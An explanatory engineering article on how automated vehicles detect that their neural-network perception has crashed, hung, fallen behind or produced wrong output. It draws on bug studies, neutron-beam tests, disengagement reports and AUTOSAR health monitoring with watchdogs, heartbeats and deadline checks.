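# Detecting That a Self-Driving Car's Neural-Network Perception Has Stopped Working, and Bringing the Car to a Safe State

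## What a perception module does and what it means for it to stop

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computer steers, brakes and accelerates for long stretches without a human at the controls. The computer needs an up-to-date description of where other road users are, how fast they are moving, where the lanes run and which space is free. The perception module is the software and hardware that produce this description from camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Its central part is a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules.

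Every later stage of the driving system depends on this module. If its output stops, lags or no longer matches the street, the car keeps planning from outdated or wrong information. Engineers therefore add a supervisor, a separate component that checks whether the module is working and triggers a response if it is not. Both tasks need care, because "working" can mean several things and a car cannot simply be switched off at speed.

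### From the shutter to the brakes

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility in enough detail to follow one camera frame through it. The front camera captures a frame every 33 milliseconds. The processing chain starts a new cycle every 100 milliseconds, so roughly every third frame enters the chain.

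Preprocessing typically resizes each camera image and converts its colours. A neural network then extracts features from each camera's view. A second stage projects those features onto a common bird's-eye view and fuses them with the lidar and radar data. This produces tracked objects, lanes and an occupancy grid, which is a map of which patches of ground are occupied. A merging step extrapolates the results of side branches, such as sign recognition, to the moment of the camera exposure and adds them. A planner, also a neural network, then works out where to drive, and the chain outputs a trajectory of 50 points covering the next five seconds. A motion controller follows the trajectory by issuing steering and brake commands.

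This takes 296 milliseconds on average from shutter to planner output, against a budget of 350. At 50 km/h the car travels about four metres in that time, so even a working perception module describes the scene as it was slightly earlier. The motion controller and the brakes add further delay.

A drawback of a five-second trajectory is that the controller can keep following it for a while after perception has stopped, without a passenger noticing anything wrong. In version 3.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system, timers trigger both planning and control. Steady brake commands are therefore poor evidence that perception is still producing output.

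The sensors produce data at different rates. *All You Need for Object Detection*, a 2025 survey of detection methods, gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames per second for cameras, 10 to 20 for lidar and 10 to 30 for radar. Individual vehicles can differ. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) reports that the cars used to collect the nuScenes research dataset ran their cameras at only 12 frames per second, their lidar at 20 and their radars at 13. A gap of 100 milliseconds is normal for a lidar running at 10 frames per second but means about three missing frames from a camera running at 30, so a supervisor needs a separate expected interval for each channel.

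### Running, fresh, right

Whoever designs a supervisor has to keep three questions apart. Is the module running? Is its output fresh? Is its output right?

A perception module's output is stale when it is based on pictures that are too old, which can happen while the module appears to run normally. For example, a car is driving at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps off the kerb between two of them. The perception process still sends its heartbeat, a periodic signal that it is running, and the watchdog, a timer that triggers a reaction unless something resets it, never expires. But a backlog of pictures has built up in front of the network, so each object list is based on a picture that is one second old. The list arrives on time but places the pedestrian on the kerb. Since that picture was taken, the car has travelled 14 metres and the pedestrian has walked more than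 a metre into the lane.

Even without the backlog, the network can process the current picture and miss the pedestrian, whose dark coat blends into the side of the van. The module is running and its output is up to date, but it describes the lane as empty. Engineers call it a silent failure when a module sends plausible but wrong output without signaling an error.

Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues (2018), in *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, trace the distinction between whether a component is running and how well it performs to Markus Maurer's work on early research vehicles. Maurer collected heartbeats and message counters to check whether sensors and processes were running, and kept these separate from measures of quality, such as how far a controller overshot its target.

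Freshness is the easier of the two remaining questions, provided the data carries its exposure time. In an earlier version of the Sony Honda computer, the merging step stamped its output with the time of merging, and every later component inherited that stamp. A supervisor that relied on it would have accepted old data as new. Saito and colleagues now carry the exposure time as a tag through the whole chain. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes TILDE, a tool for Autoware, another open-source driving system. TILDE tracks the freshness of each message and detects missed deadlines during operation.

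A timestamp cannot show whether the output is right, so the supervisor also needs information about the street from a source other than the module it is checking.

### Why liveness is hard to judge

Liveness monitoring checks whether a module keeps producing fresh output on time, not whether the output is right. This is fairly easy for a brake controller, which repeats the same short calculation at fixed intervals. Engineers can put a firm upper limit on its running time, and a pressure sensor shows whether a command took effect.

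A neural network's running time can depend on what is in front of the camera. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed seven perception networks, and for four of them the slowest run took over 100 milliseconds longer than the fastest. The lane detector LaneNet averaged 82 milliseconds with a spread of 282. Across city, residential and open-road pictures, running time changed greatly for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes candidate objects and then examines each one, but not for YOLOv3, which does everything in a single pass.

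The hardware is old and the absolute figures will have improved, but the mechanism remains. *All You Need for Object Detection* reports that the delay of three-dimensional pipelines still varies with scene density. Such a module may well be slowest on a crowded street, where a delay is most dangerous.

The second difficulty is that the neural network runs on a graphics processor or similar accelerator, while an ordinary processor core prepares the picture and collects the result. A heartbeat from the core proves only that the core is running. The accelerator may have hung or be busy with another job. Liu and colleagues name competition for memory, CPU and GPU as one cause of varying running times, and they closed all other user applications for their detailed measurements. In a car, perception has to run alongside other software. Each of the two main chips in the Sony Honda computer, for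 example, runs more than 50 software components at once.

A working detector correctly sends an empty object list when the road is deserted, but a detector that has stopped responding to its input can send the same list. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for a model car, in which each entry in the object list holds a class, dimensions, a distance, a confidence level and the time of sensing. If the time of sensing is stored only with each object, an empty list has no timestamp, so the supervisor also cannot tell whether the list is recent. A timestamp on the whole message solves that problem, but the supervisor still cannot tell from an empty list whether the detector is working.

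### The other meaning of liveness

Computer scientists use the word "liveness" in a different sense, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A liveness property is that something good eventually happens, and a safety property is that something bad never happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined liveness precisely in 1985: P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β such that the run αβ satisfies P.

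"The module will eventually send another object list" is a property of this kind. Even after an hour of silence the list could still arrive, so a supervisor, which can only observe the module for a finite time, can never refute the claim.

Engineers therefore monitor a bounded version, which requires an output within T milliseconds. If T passes without an output, the requirement has been violated, and no later output can undo that. This makes the bounded version a safety property in Lamport's sense, which has nothing to do with injuries, so liveness monitoring in a car is strictly a check on a safety property.

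The check depends on this bound, and somebody has to choose its value. LaneNet finished in under 160 milliseconds more than 95% of the time, but its slowest runs took about 340. At ten frames per second, a limit of 160 milliseconds could cause a false alarm about every two seconds even when the detector is healthy. If the limit is 340 milliseconds instead, a car at 50 km/h travels almost five metres before the supervisor can detect a failure.

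### Failing safely at speed

A bench saw that develops a fault can be made safe by cutting the power. The saw is fail-safe, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as stopping the specified function and moving to a well-defined condition that maintains a safe state. A fail-silent component produces no output after a failure. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault, perhaps in reduced form, though Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for undiminished performance and call the reduced kind "fail-degraded".

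They leave "fail-silent" out of their own scheme, partly because it is informative when a component that normally transmits all the time suddenly goes silent. This helps with perception, because a supervisor can notice a missing message, whereas an empty object list looks the same as a clear road. A fail-silent perception module therefore has to send nothing when it fails, not an empty list.

Whether a perception module can safely stop sending output depends on the rest of the vehicle. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If a faulty motor stops applying torque, the motor itself has failed safely, but the car can still steer only if the other motor works. Likewise, if a perception module stops sending output, something else on board must be able to bring the car to a stop.

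A car braking from 120 km/h at 6 metres per second squared takes five and a half seconds and more than 90 metres to stop. The lane may bend within that distance, and a lorry may be following close behind. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) gives the general rule that a system must be fail-operational when deactivating it does not immediately lead to a safe state.

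Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A car that drives at a suitable speed with enough distance to others is therefore in a safe state. A minimal risk condition is narrower. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre that brings the car to this state is the minimal risk manoeuvre.

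*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) points out that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, so it may not be a safe state. Many texts wrongly treat the two terms as equivalent. A car that has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway may have reached the least risky state available and still be in serious danger.

Who brings the car to the minimal risk condition depends on its level of automation, which the engineering association SAE International rates from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a human supervises the driving at all times, so the system can respond to a fault by asking that person to take over. At Level 3, the human may look away but must be ready to take over when asked, and the car has to keep driving until they do. From Level 4 on, there may be nobody to ask, and the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Under the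 EU rules for fully automated vehicles, a remote operator may request a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive the vehicle.

### Malfunction and insufficient performance

Two international standards cover different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken component, a crashed program or a memory error that corrupts a result. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but still perform too poorly for the situation. Aslam and colleagues mention a 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. A detector can make that error even when every part is working. The European Commission makes the same distinction between "functional safety" and "operational safety", and lists missed and false detections under the second. A hung process is a malfunction, but a missed pedestrian can fall into either category. Low sun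 may have caused a fault-free network to miss the pedestrian, or a flipped bit may have corrupted one of the network's weights. The object list looks the same in both cases, and the supervisor has to react before anyone can determine the cause.

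## How neural-network modules stop working, and how often

A perception module can fail in eight main ways, listed from most to least visible. The simplest check is a timeout, which raises an alarm if no message arrives within a set time. It works well when the failed module stops sending messages, but poorly otherwise.

| Failure | What the planner receives | Does a timeout reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
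| Process crash | Nothing | Yes |
| Hang | Nothing, although the process still exists | Yes, if it watches the output and not a separate heartbeat |
| Missed deadlines | Late lists, or regular lists based on old pictures | Only if it measures the age of the picture |
| Lost sensor input | Nothing, or lists with a blind area | Only if the output stops or each sensor has its own timeout |
| Frozen or repeated frames | Regular lists of a scene that never changes | Only if each frame keeps its original exposure time |
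| Invalid numbers | An empty list, or objects without a usable position | No |
| Corrupted weights | Wrong lists, picture after picture | No |
| Plausible but wrong output | A normal-looking list | No |

### Crashes and hangs

A process crashes when the operating system terminates it, typically after an illegal memory access or an error that the program does not handle. A process hangs when it still exists but no longer responds to input. A common cause of hangs is a deadlock, where two parts of a program that run in parallel each wait for the other to release a resource. If a third part sends the heartbeat, it can keep doing so while the part that runs the network waits forever.

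*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs that the developers of Apollo and Autoware had fixed by July 2019. Of these, 53 made the software crash and only three made it hang. Twenty of the crash bugs were in perception, more than in any other component. Almost a quarter of perception bugs caused crashes, compared with 6% of planning bugs. Across both systems, the most common causes of crashes were wrong configuration (13), faulty algorithms (12) and memory errors (10), which can occur in any large program. All three hangs came from errors in coordinating parallel tasks, and one of them was in object tracking.

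These figures count repairs, so they don't measure how often modules fail on the road. One bug may crash the module at every start and another only once in a thousand hours. Garcia and colleagues add that the bug reports rarely indicate whether a crash would endanger a moving car. Hangs may also be underrepresented, because they often leave no error message, whereas crashes usually do.

The software that should catch failures has bugs too. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 fixes in the same two systems up to November 2023 and assigned 24 of them to system monitoring and 10 to emergency response. In one Autoware bug, the code correctly detected that the last perception message was too old, but then deleted the signals from an external source instead of the outdated signals in that message.

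### Late, missing and repeated pictures

A module falls behind when processing each picture takes longer than the time between pictures. This can happen when a scene is crowded, when other programs compete for the same hardware, or when the graphics processor gets too hot and lowers its clock speed.

Even a small slowdown can leave the planner working from old pictures. Suppose a picture arrives every 100 milliseconds, a hot processor needs 110 milliseconds for each one, and the software processes them in order. The module still sends a list every 110 milliseconds, so a 150-millisecond timeout never expires. But each list is 10 milliseconds more out of date than the one before, and after ten seconds the planner is using pictures that are about one second old. If the software instead always takes the newest picture and discards any others that are waiting, the lists stay current and the module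 only skips a picture now and then.

Sensor input can disappear because of a loose connector, a dead camera, an overloaded network or a software bug. Nine of the bugs that Garcia and colleagues classified prevented a camera from capturing images. If the stage that combines the sensors waits for every sensor, its output stops and a timeout reveals the problem. If it continues with the remaining sensors, the planner still receives object lists on time, but they contain nothing from the area that only the lost sensor covered. Continuing can be the better choice, since a car with one dead camera may still be able to reach the roadside, but the planner then needs a signal that identifies the uncovered area.

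A camera or its driver software can also deliver the same picture repeatedly, for example when a memory buffer stops receiving new data. The network processes each copy normally and finds the same objects in the same places. If the software timestamps pictures on arrival instead of at exposure, every copy looks new. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, summarises a hazard analysis of a driverless taxi in which one malfunction is a sensor "stuck reporting same" objects.

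### Wrong numbers inside the network

Neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a largest possible value (65,504 in the 16-bit format that many accelerators use). A larger result becomes "infinity", and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, short for "not a number". Almost any calculation that involves a NaN produces another NaN, so a single NaN can spread through the later layers.

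A detector usually keeps a candidate object only if its confidence is above a threshold. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a candidate whose confidence is NaN is dropped. If NaNs have spread across the whole picture, the module can still send its object list on time, but with nothing in it. Similarly, if an object's distance is NaN, a planner rule such as "brake if the distance is below 20 metres" does not trigger.

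Weights are the numbers a network learns in training. They stay in memory during the drive and the network uses them for every picture, so an error in a weight lasts until the software reloads it. A faulty update or a single flipped bit can corrupt weights. The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in 32 bits, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably produce infinities and NaNs in the next layers. A change of intermediate size may remove one or two objects from the list of detected objects and leave the rest intact.

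*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reviews experiments that expose machine-learning hardware to radiation. In one, an NVIDIA Jetson, a small embedded computer, kept producing output errors when its main memory was inside the beam. In another, researchers testing a deep-learning processor counted consecutive wrong outputs as one error and did not report how long each series lasted. Duration matters for a car because object tracking may compensate for one wrong output but not for a minute of them.

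The hardest failure to notice is a normal-looking list of detected objects that has a wrong entry or is missing a pedestrian. A hardware error can cause this, but so can low sun or an unfamiliar object, even when every component is working.

### Graphics processors in a neutron beam

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that strikes a chip can flip a bit or disturb a calculation. This happens too rarely in a single computer to study directly, so researchers put chips in a neutron beam. At the intensity used in the experiments below, one second in the beam corresponds to roughly 30 years of exposure at sea level.

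Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, exposed two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors, Kepler and the newer Volta, to neutron beams at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England. The total exposure was equivalent to more than two million years of natural operation. The processors ran eight algorithms according to the paper's text, or ten according to its table, ranging from sorting and matrix multiplication to the object detector YOLOv3. One watchdog restarted the algorithm if it stopped responding, and another cut and restored the computer's power if the whole machine stopped responding.

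The researchers distinguished crashes and hangs from silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but its result is wrong. They ran the algorithms with and without error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit. If it detects two, it stops the program.

Without error correction, silent corruption was on average 1.2 times as frequent as crashes and hangs on Kepler and 4.1 times as frequent on Volta. With error correction, crashes and hangs were instead 2.2 times as frequent as silent corruption on Kepler and 2.7 times as frequent on Volta, partly because error correction repairs many silent errors and partly because it deliberately stops the program when it finds an error it cannot repair. Error correction raised the rate of crashes and hangs by a factor of up to 1.4 on Kepler and up to 13.7 on Volta, whose main memory is so close to the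 processor that the beam hit both.

Trading wrong numbers for crashes usually helps a supervisor, since a timeout can catch a crash but not a wrong number. However, the car then has to manage without its perception module more often.

Unlike the average network, YOLOv3 on Kepler crashed or hung about five times as often as it produced silent errors, even without error correction. YOLOv3 has more than 100 layers, and for each one the CPU has to start several small programs on the graphics processor. A crash can occur at each start and each transfer of data.

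Without error correction, most crashes and hangs happened because a bit flipped in a stored memory address and the program then tried to use memory it could not access. Error correction reduced these failures by up to 92% on Kepler and 98% on Volta. Most of the remaining failures were memory errors that could not be corrected, failed attempts to start a program on the graphics processor, and system crashes with no traceable cause.

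NVIDIA's software could supply an error code in every case except those system crashes. A supervisor that reads the code can react immediately instead of waiting for a watchdog to expire, though the watchdog is still needed for system crashes. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues expect reading the code to save time but don't measure how much. They assume that a car's graphics processor handles 40 frames per second, or one every 25 milliseconds, so the car would lose four frames while waiting for a watchdog set to 100 milliseconds.

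In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues tested two versions of the detector YOLO, the detector Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet. Crashes and hangs were more likely than silent errors in every configuration. The researchers also checked how many silent errors changed the network's answer, for example by adding a nonexistent object or missing a real one.

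With error-correcting memory turned on, 61% of the silent errors in YOLOv1 were harmful, compared with 25% in Faster R-CNN and between 21% and 27% in YOLOv3. With it off, the shares were 8% for YOLOv1 and 5% for Faster R-CNN. The shares were higher with error correction because it mainly removed harmless errors. It did little against the harmful ones, many of which start in the computing circuits, which it doesn't protect. A car therefore needs other checks on the object list even if its memory corrects errors.

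Kepler and Volta are old designs, and the cards in these tests came from data centres, not cars. Other hardware and networks behave differently. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues irradiated six vision transformers, a newer type of image network, running on Google's low-power Coral accelerator. The number of attention heads, the main computing blocks of such a network, affected the error rate far more than the size of the heads did. The operating system can also matter. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* cites a neutron test in which running Linux on an embedded chip made interruptions more frequent without a comparable change in silent corruption.

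*Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) reports a mean time to failure of up to 87 months for a deep-learning processor, counting only errors that matter for the classification. Neutron flux rises steeply with altitude, so the figure needs converting to road conditions before it applies to a car.

### Disengagements in California

Neutrons are only one cause of failure, and reports from test vehicles cover many more. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, in which a vehicle switches from automated to manual driving. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 automated miles and 5,328 disengagements.

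Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning and control. Another 33.6% came from the computing system. This category includes hangs, crashes, overloaded processors, sensor problems and networks that could not handle the amount of data. A Nissan entry from January 2016 reads "Software module froze", and a Volkswagen entry from November 2014 lists "watchdog error" as the reason for asking the driver to take over.

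The shares appear to be based on far fewer cases than the total. The breakdown by cause covers only five manufacturers, and the causes of almost all of Tesla's disengagements were unknown. The other four, Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, reported 1,431 disengagements. Volkswagen attributed 83% of its 260 disengagements to the computing system, and these made up almost half of the four manufacturers' computing faults. Without Volkswagen, the share of computing faults would fall from about a third to 22%.

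The rates differ even more. The same figures work out to one disengagement due to a computing fault every 69 miles at Volkswagen and every 6,300 miles at Waymo. Some of this gap may be real, since Waymo had tested far more, but some may come from the reporting, because each company chose its own format and decided what counted as a technology failure. Banerjee and colleagues think underreporting is likely but could not estimate its extent. They also suspect a measurement error in a Volkswagen entry that lists the driver's reaction time as almost four hours.

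More recent reports have similar weaknesses. Khan, LeMaster and Najm examined 14,778 disengagements from 2022 and 2023 and assigned 17% of those with a known cause to the system category, including 9% to hardware and 6% to software. Delayed sensor input accounted for only 67 cases. The companies and categories had changed since 2016, so these figures don't show that computing faults have become rarer.

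A single company can shift the result. The share of cases attributed to the system doubled from 12% in 2022 to 24% in 2023, when the number of such cases rose by 626. About 440 of the additional cases came from Motional, which filed many more reports in 2023 and attributed 95% of them to the system. The descriptions are also brief and repetitive, with only 542 different descriptions across 14,778 reports. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened and leaves out cases in which nothing bad would have happened.

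An analysis of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 attributed 69% to insufficient performance and 14% to faults. If those figures are roughly right, a supervisor that detects only crashes and hangs would miss most of the problems that make test drivers take over.

### What a failure rate would require

Calculating how often a current production module fails requires the number of failures, the operating hours, and the exact hardware and software version. The bug studies contain no operating hours. The California reports come from test vehicles whose software changed during the year. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, some purely as a precaution, and nobody knows whether the module would have failed in those precautionary cases.

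The neutron experiments on graphics processors give only relative error rates, because the researchers withheld the absolute ones as business-sensitive. Chip makers do have absolute rates. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes how NVIDIA measures its chips' error rates and supplies them to customers. A car maker can use these figures for its hardware, but they do not cover software bugs, overheating or loose connectors.

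Bug reports and disengagement reports also undercount silent failures, because somebody has to notice an error before it can be reported. If a detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car drives past and nobody files a report. Researchers can catch such errors in a beam experiment because they know the correct output and can compare every result with it.

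## Heartbeats, deadlines and watchdogs

A supervisor can detect a crash or a hang without information about the road, because it only has to check whether expected signals have stopped. Cars do this with a chain of monitors. The perception module reports to a health monitor, a program that checks the timing and order of the reports. The health monitor keeps resetting a hardware watchdog, a timer circuit that restarts the computer if the resets stop.

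### From checkpoint to restart

The chain starts with a checkpoint, a point in the module's code at which the module reports that it has got this far. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers, standardises what happens next. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) contains the checking algorithms, and AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) covers the reactions on its platform for powerful vehicle computers:

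1. The module calls a reporting function whenever it reaches a checkpoint.
2. The health monitor compares the reports with limits that engineers have configured.
3. If the reports violate a limit, the monitor notifies State Management, the component that decides which groups of processes run. State Management can then switch the faulty group to another state.
4. If State Management does not acknowledge the notification in time, or answers that it cannot handle the failure, the monitor triggers the hardware watchdog.
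5. The watchdog usually restarts the whole machine.

Each link covers a failure that the previous one misses. A module can report a missing picture but not its own hang. The health monitor detects the hang, but it depends on the same operating system. CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide to Linux for vehicles, points out that a kernel panic, which halts the core of the operating system after a serious error, also stops systemd, the Linux program that starts and monitors other programs. An external watchdog keeps counting during the panic and restarts the computer. It also restarts the computer if the health monitor crashes and stops resetting the watchdog.

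AUTOSAR treats a watchdog restart as a last resort because it affects every function on the machine, so a hung detector does not normally trigger one. If planning runs on the same machine as perception, a restart stops both, and another computer has to control the car until they are running again.

The health monitor handles crashes differently from hangs. When a process terminates, even unexpectedly, the monitor stops supervising it and sets its results to "correct". Execution Management, the component that starts and stops processes, detects the crash at once, so engineers have to make sure that this also triggers a reaction. Otherwise a detector that crashes could cause less of an alarm than one that hangs.

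The health monitor can also run inside the process it monitors. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for cars, provides its *Health Monitor* as a library that runs this way, and a separate launch manager checks that the library is still reporting. This design needs less communication between processes, but a memory error in the application could also damage the monitor. The project accepted the design in January 2026. Its *FMEA (Failure Modes and Effects Analysis)* justifies the decision partly by citing protected memory and partly by citing the rule that all code in the process must follow a development process for safety-related software. In a perception module, that rule would have to cover the software that runs the neural network.

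When the library detects a failure, it sends the launch manager a message and stops its own heartbeat. The message arrives before the heartbeat timeout expires, but only if the library still works. Eclipse S-CORE therefore requires engineers to calculate the worst-case reaction time from the launch manager's timeout, not from the message.

### Hardware watchdogs

The simplest hardware watchdog restarts the computer if no reset signal arrives within a set time. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* notes that this detects only a complete stall and cannot show whether individual tasks finish on time. Two refinements make it harder for faulty software to keep the watchdog satisfied:

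- A window watchdog also rejects signals that come too early. It can detect a program that is stuck in a short loop and sends the reset signal thousands of times a second.
- A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a number and expects the result of a particular calculation in return. A program that merely repeats the same signal fails this test.

A correct answer shows that the processor can calculate and ran the answering code, but it only shows that the detector is running if the answer depends on the detector's checkpoints.

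The watchdog also needs its own clock. If it runs on the processor's clock and that clock stops, the program and the watchdog stop together. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the module and its monitor. A shared power supply creates the same problem, so In Compliance Magazine recommends a watchdog outside the main chip with its own clock and reliable power.

Restarting the whole system can be excessive when only one part has stalled, so some watchdogs have two outputs. In one of the magazine's examples, the first output resets a stuck sensor connection after 50 milliseconds, and the second restarts the whole system after 500 milliseconds.

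Chip makers can also put watchdogs next to the accelerator that runs the neural network. D-Robotics, a maker of robotics chips, lists 18 watchdogs on one chip, eight of them for its neural-network accelerator. Two others monitor the main processor, with timeouts of 161 and 5,162 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 72 metres during the longer timeout.

Default timeouts can be far longer. PHYTEC's *Hardware Watchdog*, a manual for an embedded Linux board, gives a default of 60 seconds, during which the same car would travel more than 800 metres. Only one program at a time can control a Linux watchdog. TQ-Group's *Using systemd to control the hardware watchdog* explains that if another program opens it first, systemd's own watchdog setting has no effect. The watchdog may then run normally while the program that resets it has no information about the state of the other software.

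### Counting heartbeats

AUTOSAR calls its check on regular heartbeats alive supervision. The monitor counts how often the module reaches a checkpoint during a fixed period, the reference cycle. If it expects E reports and the lower and upper margins are a and b, it accepts any count n for which

E − a ≤ n ≤ E + b.

Too many reports also count as a failure, because they can mean that the module is skipping work or is stuck in a loop.

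A separate counter starts at zero, rises by one after each failed cycle and falls by one after each correct cycle, but never goes below zero. The monitor raises the alarm only when this counter exceeds the tolerance, so with a tolerance of one, it raises the alarm when the counter reaches two.

Suppose a detector sends 30 object lists a second and reports a checkpoint with each. The monitor should then receive six reports in each 200-millisecond reference cycle. With both margins set to one, it accepts five to seven reports, and it tolerates one failed cycle. How long after the detector hangs does the monitor raise the alarm?

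The answer depends on whether the detector hangs before or after its fifth report in the cycle:

- **Before the fifth report:** The current cycle fails. The next contains no reports and fails too, so the alarm comes 400 milliseconds after the start of the cycle in which the detector hung.
- **After the fifth report:** The current cycle still passes. The next two fail, so the alarm comes 600 milliseconds after the start of that cycle.

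The reports are 33 milliseconds apart, and the first can come at any point in the first 33 milliseconds of the cycle. The fifth therefore comes between 133 and 167 milliseconds after the cycle starts. The delay is shortest if the detector hangs just before a fifth report that was due at 167 milliseconds, and longest if it hangs just after a fifth report at 133:

- Shortest delay: 400 − 167 = 233 milliseconds
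- Longest delay: 600 − 133 = 467 milliseconds

At 50 km/h the car travels between 3.2 and 6.5 metres in that time, before any reaction begins. These figures assume perfectly regular reports and a failure counter that starts at zero. If the previous cycle had already failed, the alarm could come after only 33 milliseconds.

Setting the tolerance to zero would shorten both delays by 200 milliseconds, but two missing lists in one cycle would then be enough to trigger an alarm. A later section covers how to balance faster alarms against fewer false alarms.

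The same settings let some faults continue indefinitely. A detector that slows from 30 to 25 lists a second still delivers five per cycle and passes every check. A detector that alternates between 200 milliseconds of normal work and 200 milliseconds of silence can also go undetected if the silences line up with the reference cycles. Every other cycle then fails, so the counter alternates between one and zero and never triggers the alarm.

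The specification defines its two margins inconsistently, which matters when they are unequal. The algorithm subtracts MinMargin from the expected count and adds MaxMargin, so MinMargin is the number of missing reports allowed and MaxMargin is the number of extra ones, but the parameter list defines them the other way round. An engineer who follows the list to allow two missing reports and no extra ones would instead allow two extra reports and no missing ones.

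### Deadlines and order

Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints and compares it with a minimum and a maximum. In a detector, the first checkpoint could be when the program sends an image to the graphics processor, and the second when the result comes back. If the result has not arrived by the maximum time, the monitor raises the alarm immediately. Unlike alive supervision, deadline supervision tolerates no failures.

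This can be much faster than counting. With a maximum of 100 milliseconds, a 30 Hz detector whose graphics processor hangs would trigger an alarm within about 133 milliseconds, because the next picture arrives at most 33 milliseconds after the hang. The minimum can catch results that arrive too early. If a result comes back after one millisecond when the network normally needs 20, the graphics processor has probably returned an error instead of running the network.

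However, the clock starts only at the first checkpoint. If the camera fails and the detector keeps waiting for a picture, it never reaches that checkpoint, so it cannot miss the deadline.

Logical supervision checks whether the module reaches its checkpoints in an allowed order. Engineers draw up a graph of the permitted steps between checkpoints such as "picture received", "network finished" and "list sent". If an error makes the program skip the network and send an empty list, it goes straight from "picture received" to "list sent". That step is not in the graph, so the monitor raises the alarm. The check runs only when the module reports a checkpoint, so it cannot detect that a module has stopped reporting.

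The table compares the three algorithms for one detector. Here, alive supervision counts the lists the detector sends, and deadline supervision measures the time from handing over a picture to receiving the result.

| Fault | Alive supervision | Deadline supervision | Logical supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graphics processor hangs | Detects it | Detects it, often sooner | Misses it |
| No pictures arrive | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
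| The program skips the network and sends an empty list | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The network slows from 30 to 25 lists a second | Misses it with the settings above | Detects it if the maximum is short enough | Misses it |
| The network runs normally but overlooks a pedestrian | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Where the heartbeat belongs

A heartbeat is useful only if it stops when the work it monitors stops. The easiest way to program one is in a separate thread, which runs in parallel with the rest of the program, but that thread can keep sending heartbeats after the network has hung.

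*Health monitoring*, the Android Open Source Project's guide for Android's vehicle platform, recommends sending the heartbeat directly after the main work. For a detector, this means after the graphics processor has returned its results. A program usually hands the calculation to the graphics processor and continues without waiting, so a heartbeat sent directly after the handover would show only that the job had been accepted. The safest order is to wait for the result, check that the graphics processor reported no error, and then send the heartbeat.

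The Android guide also gives a formula for the timeout, which is the heartbeat period times the number of periods that may pass, plus the duration of the work. In its example, the period is 500 milliseconds, two periods may pass, and the work takes 200 milliseconds, so the timeout is 1,200 milliseconds. That would be slow for a car's perception, but Google's platform is meant for systems that are not safety-critical, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Open Drive*.

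A heartbeat that depends on results also stops when the camera fails, even if the detector is fine. Adding a second checkpoint at the arrival of each picture lets the supervisor distinguish the two faults. If both checkpoints stop reporting, the fault is probably in the camera or its connection. If pictures still arrive but results do not, the fault is probably in the detector.

AUTOSAR warns that a single checkpoint can show only that the application, or one part of it, runs cyclically and on time. Checkpoints at every branch would reveal much more, but they would make the configuration large and complex. Since a detector repeats the same few steps for every image, a reasonable compromise may be to place checkpoints where the image arrives, where it is handed over, where the result is produced and where the result is sent.

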